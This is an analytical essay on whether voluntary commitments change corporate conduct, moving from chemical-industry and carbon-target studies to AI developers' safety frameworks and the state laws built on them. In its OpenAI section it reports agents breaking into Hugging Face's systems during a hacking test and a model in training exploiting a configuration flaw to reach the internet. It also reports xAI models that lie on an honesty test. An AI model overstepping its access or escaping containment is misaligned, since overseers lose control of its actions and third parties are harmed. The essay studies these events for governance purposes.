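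After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry had a very bad reputation. At the end of the decade, its trade association responded by requiring members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as preventing pollution. Most trade associations have no reason to police their members, but Jennifer Nash observes that some have imposed environmental codes in industries that the public regards as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

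*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program led members to pollute less. The test was unusually strong because federal law required factories to report their toxic chemical releases whether or not their owners belonged to the association. This provided comparable figures for several thousand plants inside and outside the program.

Members tended to pollute more than similar firms that didn't belong. After the program began, they improved no faster than those firms, and by some measures more slowly. One would expect members to improve faster even if the program did nothing, because a dirty plant usually has cheap improvements left to make, such as fixing leaks.

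King and Lenox conclude that opportunism can overcome the pressure to conform even in a powerful program, and that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". Economists who later tried to correct for selection again found no reduction in pollution at members' plants, and in some of their estimates these plants became dirtier relative to others.

A company in the program might have believed that the program was working. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the whole industry had been getting cleaner over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). A member could therefore have published an accurate graph of its toxic releases falling every year since it joined, but the graph would not have shown that releases were also falling at companies that never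 joined.

Lenox's explanation also suggests that critics may not need a company's promises to press it. Public pressure seems to have pushed firms to clean up whether or not they had signed the codes. Campaigners could look up a plant's pollutant releases and complain about them without first finding a promise the company had broken.

Yosie, who defended the program for the industry in the same article, replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program, which outsiders would verify. This is a fair objection to applying the original findings to the later program. The change may also be a small example of what Christensen and colleagues hope for, in which a program becomes stricter after people show that it falls short, though nothing in the article shows that the criticism caused the change. Yosie also said that a recent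 United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognized Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives. That is evidence of the program's reputation, but King and Lenox had doubted its effect on pollution, not its reputation.

### Carbon targets

The results for climate commitments are more encouraging. In *Firm Commitments*, the economists Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk studied companies around the world that had publicly committed to cutting their carbon emissions. These companies tended to cut emissions afterwards, but they also tended to have lower emissions to begin with. Many of the heaviest emitters, whose reductions would have mattered most, made no commitment. So even if the commitments led companies to cut their emissions, they may have had little effect on the total.

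Xiaoyan Jiang and colleagues, in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), asked what happened when the deadline arrived. They found 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company met its target | 633 | 61% |
| The company missed it | 88 | 8% |
| The target disappeared from the company's reporting | 320 | 31% |

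Among the 721 companies whose results are known, 88 percent met their targets. The success rate for the whole group would be 61 percent if all the companies with unknown results failed, and 92 percent if they all succeeded. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a company that had met its target would normally want people to know.

Even the lower figure is much better than we would expect if corporate targets were simply lies, but it is weaker evidence that the targets changed anything. Companies choose their own targets, and cautious ones will pick numbers they expect to reach anyway. The deadline also fell in the first year of the pandemic, when many businesses used less energy because they were partly closed.

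Jiang and colleagues also examined whether anyone had held the companies to account. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant reaction from the stock market and no significant change in the tone of media coverage, in environmental ratings or in the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. But the companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they announced their targets.

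The case for tolerating gaps between firms' commitments and their practice depends on people noticing the gaps and demanding action. Hardly anyone seems to have checked whether companies met these targets. A target with a number and a date is easy to check, but only if someone remembers the date, and in most cases the journalists and investors who had welcomed the announcement apparently forgot it.

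Most of the companies met their targets anyway, so fear of public punishment can't be the only reason. Some of the targets were presumably easy. Others may have worked through internal pressure, because a manager had to explain every year why the number was too high. The study can't separate these possibilities, which matters because an easy target changes nothing, while an internal deadline could be useful even if no journalist reads it.

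### Where change followed

Research on environmental self-policing comes closest to showing which companies keep their commitments and when. The United States Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. A factory that reports a violation under this program presents itself as one that checks its own conduct, and researchers can see whether it behaves any better afterward.

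Toffel and Short found that, on average, facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. When they divided the facilities by past behavior, they found strong evidence of this among those with clean compliance records but not among those with more troubled histories.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when facilities keep commitments to regulate themselves, using American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with poor records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of a company's own wish to behave well but "cannot replace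 traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

The finding about threats does not necessarily contradict King and Lenox, who thought self-regulation needed sanctions, because a penalty for breaking a commitment is different from a threat that gets a company to make one. A company that signs because a regulator is about to prosecute may care only about avoiding prosecution, which it achieves by signing. Selection may also explain part of the result, since regulators are more likely to threaten companies they already distrust.

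Both findings fit the view that a company should be free to decide whether to commit but should expect someone to check afterwards. Jessica Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, sums up the research as showing that regulators' "watchful eyes" matter more than their "shaking fists", though she also quotes an expert who says there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance. Short told her that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". But activists usually see less than inspectors do. An inspector can enter a plant and demand its records, while an activist often has to rely on what the company publishes.

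A commitment can also reduce the scrutiny that helps make it work. Toffel and Short found that regulators paid less attention to facilities that had promised to police themselves. This is a sensible way to save inspectors' time when a factory has a clean record. But a factory with a bad record might also get less attention and then do nothing, in which case its promise would have made things worse.

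Companies don't necessarily improve when the public can see what they do. Chemical companies' toxic releases were public, yet members of Responsible Care improved no faster than other firms. The program had no explicit penalty for members that ignored its codes. England's first salt program was also voluntary but more successful, and there a public agency set the targets and checked the results.

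It seems to help if someone inside the company is responsible for carrying out the commitment and wants it to succeed. The bankers who took campaigners' demands to their colleagues are the clearest example, though Haack et al. couldn't measure what the bankers achieved. Clean compliance records may reflect something similar. A factory that has obeyed the law for years probably has competent staff and managers who listen to them, so it could turn a new promise into new routines fairly easily.

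Commitments therefore seem to work best at companies that were already behaving fairly well. The companies that most need to improve either don't make commitments, like many of the heaviest carbon emitters, or don't keep them, like the factories with poor records. A defender of aspirational talk can reply that improvements at good companies still count, and that a standard they have tried out may be easier to require of the others. Requiring it would still take a regulator or someone else with the power to do so.

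## Whether AI developers have moved toward their published frameworks

AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, so they have a much shorter record than banks or chemical companies. But models have already reached, or may have reached, several of the thresholds in these frameworks, and each time the developer had to decide whether to keep its commitment.

Three groups of researchers have also scored many developers at once. Most scores are low, but a low score can mean that a company promised little, did little or disclosed little, depending on what the researchers measured.

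### What the scores measure

In 2023, before most developers had frameworks, the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed about three-quarters of the time and settled the rest with their co-authors.

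On average, the companies satisfied 53 percent of the 30 indicators. OpenAI satisfied the most, with 25, and Apple the fewest, with four. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores cover only conduct that companies chose to disclose. A company that guards its weights well but keeps the details secret would score zero, even though most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Some points also took little effort to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models passed the watermarking indicators because they had nothing to watermark. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

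The study also has no baseline, so it can't show what the commitments changed. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but companies have to do that anyway to sell them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem complicates research on carbon targets.

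By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses only the text of the frameworks. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave fewer points for wording such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that copied the best existing treatment of every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies could have promised much more by borrowing from other companies' frameworks.

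These scores measure only how good a company's written promises are. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research and reports on individual models, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. The SaferAI researchers add that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

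Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without explaining why. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts fuller versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated research as a large acceleration, such as a doubling, over the pace of 2020–2024. Its new version compared progress with unspecified "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The researchers caution that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal process, but outsiders cannot tell whether either company did.

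The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their published frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. At least three companies' grades had fallen since the previous winter's index, and only Meta's had risen, though the institute had added two indicators and a new expert since then.

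Two of the index's six domains allow a rough comparison between what companies wrote and what they did. The experts graded published frameworks in one and the tests that companies had actually carried out in the other:

| Company | Published framework | Testing carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- |
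| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Companies with better frameworks also tended to test more. This counts against the view that frameworks are purely for show, but it doesn't show that writing a framework led anyone to test, since a company that cares about safety would probably do both. Even the leading companies left large gaps, and none of the nine had run a trial of how much its flagship model in the index helps people cause harm. The experts relied on public material and five companies' survey answers, and couldn't verify either.

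The experts also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally. Unlike most missed carbon targets, these retreats received press coverage, including Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

None of the three assessments compares a company's conduct before and after it made a commitment. Better evidence comes from what companies did when particular commitments came due.

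### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In October 2024, Anthropic published what it described as a non-binding plan for the protections it would need once its models became more dangerous. The defenses against misuse would have four layers: controls that adjusted the safeguards to the user, classifiers that screened conversations as they happened, checks on conversations afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold that required them.

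This is the clearest case of a developer raising its practice to meet a published text, and there is good reason to think the text caused the change. Holden Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak without the policy. Outside pressure was weak at the time. California had not yet passed its law, and Anthropic had a reason to hold back because the classifiers blocked some of its customers' harmless requests. Anthropic's staff might still have built similar defenses without any policy because they were worried about biological weapons. The main evidence against that possibility is the opinion of Karnofsky, who helped create the policy.

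The security side of the standard is less impressive. On May 14, 2025, about a week before activating the protections, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers it had to protect its model weights against. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore did not require protection against a skilled employee who set out to steal a model, even if no government was involved.

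Anthropic called this a minor revision, and it may have been sensible if Karnofsky is right that protecting against such colleagues was unrealistic. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the old standard, because the company changed it just before it would have applied.

Anthropic had already adjusted its policy after falling short in smaller ways. In October 2024, it published a review of its first year under the policy, including what it had got wrong. It had finished its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that rushed tests are worse.

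A company that reports its own failures is doing what Christensen and colleagues ask for. But Anthropic concluded from these failures both that it had to track its compliance better and that its policies needed more flexibility.

### Roadmap goals

Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 and has since reported meeting at least three of its goals. On April 2, it announced that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects and completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. In October, it reported meeting its red-teaming goal.

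The two goals Anthropic met in April are weak evidence that the Roadmap changed anything. A company can meet a goal of launching projects by starting them, and Anthropic met both goals within six weeks of publishing them, so the work was probably well under way already. Anthropic did replace the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. The red-teaming goal was a harder test because Anthropic had been unsure it would meet it.

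Anthropic judged its own success in all three cases, and its announcements don't show whether the Roadmap sped up the work or only publicized it. A missed difficult goal would be more informative, because it would show whether the company explains the failure, keeps working toward the same target, or replaces it with an easier one.

OpenAI has been similarly open about a different kind of document, its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. When the company updated the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, it acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect it and said it was exploring new training methods that might help, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This is almost exactly what Christensen and colleagues meant by aspirational talk, and OpenAI admitted the gap before critics had to point it out. But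 exploring new methods is a much looser aim than a Roadmap goal with a date.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either level, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

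OpenAI first had to apply the Critical level in the summer of 2026, soon after a serious accident. In July, during a test of hacking ability, some of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

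OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company restarted it on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was Critical. Two days later the company released the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable it had broadly deployed. Only a small group of testers initially had access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

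OpenAI therefore did roughly what its framework said it would, and accepted some drawbacks. It estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

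It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI made that judgment itself. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so no particular test result would have obliged OpenAI to wait.

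OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating. The dates partly show which reason led to which measure. Immediately after the break-in, before rating Astra, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers. It later described the two-week training pause as a response to the break-in too. After August 7, it began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. The break-in therefore probably explains most of the training pause, while the framework better explains the extra controls on Astra and the limits on its release.

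Journalists also gave both explanations. Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewriting to the breach, while the article's summary links it to Astra's approach to the Critical threshold. OpenAI also had a legal reason to follow its framework, because California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks.

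The break-in also exposed a weakness in the framework. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it was not involved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face must therefore have run on models below that level, for which the framework did not require the same safeguards during development. OpenAI could have followed this part of its framework exactly and still had the accident. Afterwards it said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to update the text. In this case its practice moved ahead of its published policy, the opposite of the gap that Christensen and colleagues discuss.

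In a second accident, on September 20, a model in training exploited a configuration flaw to get around the barriers between it and the internet. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI responded with another halt, stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. It also began to require "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and accepted that these would slow its releases. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, that it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

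OpenAI probably sacrificed more with these decisions than with anything it did for the first Astra model. They are also harder to credit to the framework, because an accident prompted the halt and a company can have safety standards it never published. The framework may still have helped. A company that has publicly promised to wait for adequate safeguards would be embarrassed to continue without them, but no evidence shows that this is why OpenAI stopped.

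### Late reports and disputed rules

Of the developers with a framework, xAI has the worst record of following it. Its framework was due in February 2025, but Gallagher notes that the draft it published that month was largely placeholders and that a fuller version came six months late. xAI had also committed to sharing test results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that reports a model's test results and limitations. Grok 4 exceeded thresholds in the draft on tests of hacking ability, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework it published the next month.

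In its final framework, xAI did set a precise limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 percent of the time. The limit may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or xAI may have stopped working on the model's honesty as soon as it could pass.

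On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a Google spokesperson said the existing ones covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and that people had therefore used the new model for seven days before Google published any evaluation of it.

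OpenAI disputed what a rule in its own framework meant. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. OpenAI replied that the rule's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both read the rule and thought it was clear.

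Gallagher is a critic who looked for failures, so her examples don't show how often companies keep their rules. They do show that publishing a framework doesn't reliably lead a company to test, report or hold back a release. But the frameworks gave critics specific commitments to cite. Nobody could have accused xAI of exceeding its limit on dishonesty if it had never published one. The complaints have had at least one small effect. When the Midas Project asked Google a second time, the spokesperson added that the company had run further safety evaluations of Deep Think before its launch.

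### Standards that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to let itself change its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework now also lets the company consider how much risk a model would add beyond the models competitors have already released. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts complained that, at all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

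Suppose three developers have safeguards that stop 95, 90 and 50 percent of attempts to use their models for serious crimes. If the first two had a clause like OpenAI's, they could weaken their safeguards until those stopped just over 50 percent of attempts, provided they judged that the overall risk would not rise much. Neither would have broken a promise, but the level of protection at all three would have been set by the least careful developer.

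OpenAI's clause responds to the same collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI did not invoke the clause to justify releasing Astra, arguing instead that the model's safeguards were sufficient. So although the clause has weakened OpenAI's commitments, there is no sign yet that it has weakened the company's safety practices.

### How the companies handled their inconsistencies

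The table matches each case, where possible, with one of Christensen and colleagues' four ways of handling charges of hypocrisy: aspirational talk, deferment, evasion and re-narration. The matches are inferences, and some are loose:

| Case | Closest match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 plan and Roadmap goals | Aspirational talk | Anthropic described things it had not yet done and later reported on them |
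| OpenAI's use of the Critical level for Astra | Aspirational talk, followed by action | OpenAI had written the rule before it had a model that dangerous |
| OpenAI's training halts and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Deferment in reverse | It delayed its products instead of its safeguards |
| xAI's late framework | Deferment | xAI kept the goal but missed the date |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Deferment, arranged in advance | OpenAI keeps the standard but may relax it if others fall short |
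| GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1 | Re-narration | Each company gave an account of its earlier rule or tests that fitted the new release |
| Anthropic's late tests and narrowed security standard | None | Anthropic changed the standard openly |
| Unexplained deletions by xAI and Google DeepMind | None | Neither company gave a reason |

Evasion is rare among AI developers. Their promises are only a few years old, and mostly the same people still run the companies, so the developers can't easily distance themselves from an earlier era.

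The cases that match none of these four ways of handling a gap are the most troublesome for the authors' argument. In all four, a company keeps talking about its ideals or its past, and the authors think critics can use this talk to demand better conduct. A company that deletes a threshold without comment gives critics much less to use, and many of them won't notice the deletion.

### A standard that its author can lower

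Christensen and colleagues value the gap between words and practice because it can embarrass a company into improving. But embarrassment also gives a company a reason to lower its standard. Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months but tests them every five. It can close the gap by paying for more frequent tests or, at almost no cost, by changing the promise to six months.

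Harsher criticism won't necessarily help, because it makes a company more eager to close the gap between its commitments and its practice, but weakening the commitments can still be easier than improving the practice. The criticism that the defense of aspirational talk relies on could therefore speed up the retreat from the ideal. This is a smaller problem for a furniture maker that has promised to use certified timber, because an outside body decides which timber qualifies. Most AI developers write and interpret their own standards and decide whether they have met them.

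Public pressure to meet a published standard works only if lowering the standard is itself embarrassing. Anthropic makes embarrassment more likely by keeping its old policies online, marking many of the changes and explaining its reasons. The SaferAI researchers cite its 2026 rewrite as proof that companies can be open about such changes. The Future of Life Institute still tells Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, so it is judging the company partly by a promise the company has dropped. But this openness did not lead to much of a penalty. Anthropic's grade in the institute's index was C+ both before and after it dropped the pledge, perhaps because it had improved in other ways.

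A company may also have good reasons to lower a standard, such as learning that a test is useless or that nobody knows how to build a safeguard it promised. Karnofsky's account suggests that punishing every such change could discourage ambitious promises. Revisions can also strengthen a policy. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

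The timing of a change can help outsiders judge whether a company has learned something or is avoiding a constraint. A standard barely restricts a company until a model comes close to it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it had to apply the standard. xAI left out its hacking thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when its leaders thought it might soon apply. Each change came when the old text had become inconvenient, though any of them might have been justified on its merits.

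In other cases, a developer kept to its standard when a model triggered it. Anthropic activated its classifiers, and OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra. Both companies could meet the standard with months of work or less and still release the model. This fits Karnofsky's view that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. None of these cases shows a developer accepting a delay because of its framework that was long enough to lose its place among the leaders, as the strictest early commitments might have required.

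## Whether AI frameworks delayed binding rules or became their basis

Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change, such as deleting a threshold. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and European rules also rely on documents of this kind. The voluntary frameworks have clearly become a basis for law, but it is harder to tell whether lawmakers would have passed stricter laws sooner without them.

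### What lawmakers took from the frameworks

According to the findings of California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the major developers had made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore required companies to publish one if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

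The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks from models it uses only internally. The company must then follow the framework. If it doesn't, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

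A company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would probably have had to explain why they weakened some of their commitments. But the law sets no standard for a good justification, so a company can still weaken its commitments as long as it publishes a reason.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding about voluntary frameworks. It covers the same ten matters but requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle them. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Officials could therefore demand more from the frameworks without another law.

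Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

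| State | Framework duty begins | Annual independent audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | No | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | January 2028 | Yes, from January 2028 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The European Union combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Providers can show that they meet these obligations by following a July 2025 code of practice. Those that don't sign the code must show equivalent compliance another way.

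Signatories must write a "Safety and Security Framework" with risk tiers based on measurable abilities. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and the company must estimate when it might build a model that exceeds its highest tier. European rules therefore push companies to publish plans for safeguards they may not yet know how to build. The penalties are also much larger than the American ones. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines on these providers of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

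Lawyers disagree about whether the American laws amount to a single standard. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. The texts are similar enough to support the second view. Governor Gavin Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York later rewrote its law to match California's.

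### A law that developers fill in

The office of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, described how Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and set up safety protocols, then announced that the law "codifies these voluntary commitments". Some developers had wanted this. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic hoped it would serve as a prototype for other companies and perhaps inform regulators about good practice. Holden Karnofsky also gave this as one of the purposes of such policies, and they achieved it.

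The laws copied the form of the frameworks but left most of the content to the companies. A developer must say how it defines its thresholds, but no state sets them. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that helps novices make biological weapons until its safeguards pass an outside test, and another promises to consider appropriate measures. Both have published a framework, but the first has taken on a serious legal duty and the second hardly any.

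Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It describes the law as a foundation but questions whether disclosure rules are enough for catastrophic risks. The Illinois audit doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, and a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

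The laws still affect companies that had promised little or nothing. Developers large enough to be covered must now publish a framework, which several signatories of the Seoul commitments had declined to do. A company that writes a strong commitment into its framework can no longer ignore it because a rival has lower standards, unless it wrote that exception into the framework, as OpenAI did.

### The bill that failed in 2024

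A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

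Opponents of SB 1047 did point to voluntary commitments. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups urged the state Assembly to vote against the bill. They wanted a national approach instead, which they said was why many of their members had signed the voluntary commitments to the White House. After the bill passed, a coalition asked Governor Newsom to veto it in a request published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association. The coalition also mentioned the White House commitments and said it would support an executive order or a bill the following year, but "the solution is not SB 1047".

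This is direct evidence that companies used voluntary promises to argue against a binding law. They also proposed the delay, suggesting another bill the next year. But the commitments they cited were the short list that companies had given the White House in 2023, not the longer frameworks. The lobbyist's argument also may not have influenced the person who read it.

Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of use, and could give the public a false sense of security. House Science Committee Democrats, in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and warned that the standards and tests the bill relied on were underdeveloped. These objections could have sunk the bill even if no company had made a voluntary promise.

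OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill, stressing its support for federal regulation in a letter to Wiener. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that the company did not criticize a single provision. A company can sincerely prefer federal law, since one national rule is easier to follow than fifty state ones, but a state that waits for Congress will have no law if Congress passes nothing.

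After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener praised the developers' commitments as admirable but warned that such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well", according to his office. A year later he turned those promises into SB 53. It seems more likely that he wanted a bill the governor would sign than that he had changed his mind about the promises' value. In the meantime, a working group that Newsom set up after the veto had recommended principles for such a law. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that Anthropic endorsed the new bill and that Meta called it a step in the right direction.

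Most of SB 1047 would have taken effect in January 2025, so the veto delayed a general law on catastrophic risk in California by about a year. The audits in SB 1047 would have started two years before those in Illinois. Its duty of reasonable care hasn't come back. The findings of SB 53 say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no section requires it.

### How New York's bill became lighter

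New York's law also lost some of its strictest parts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how legislators removed the original bill's requirement for outside auditors. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, the legislature cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

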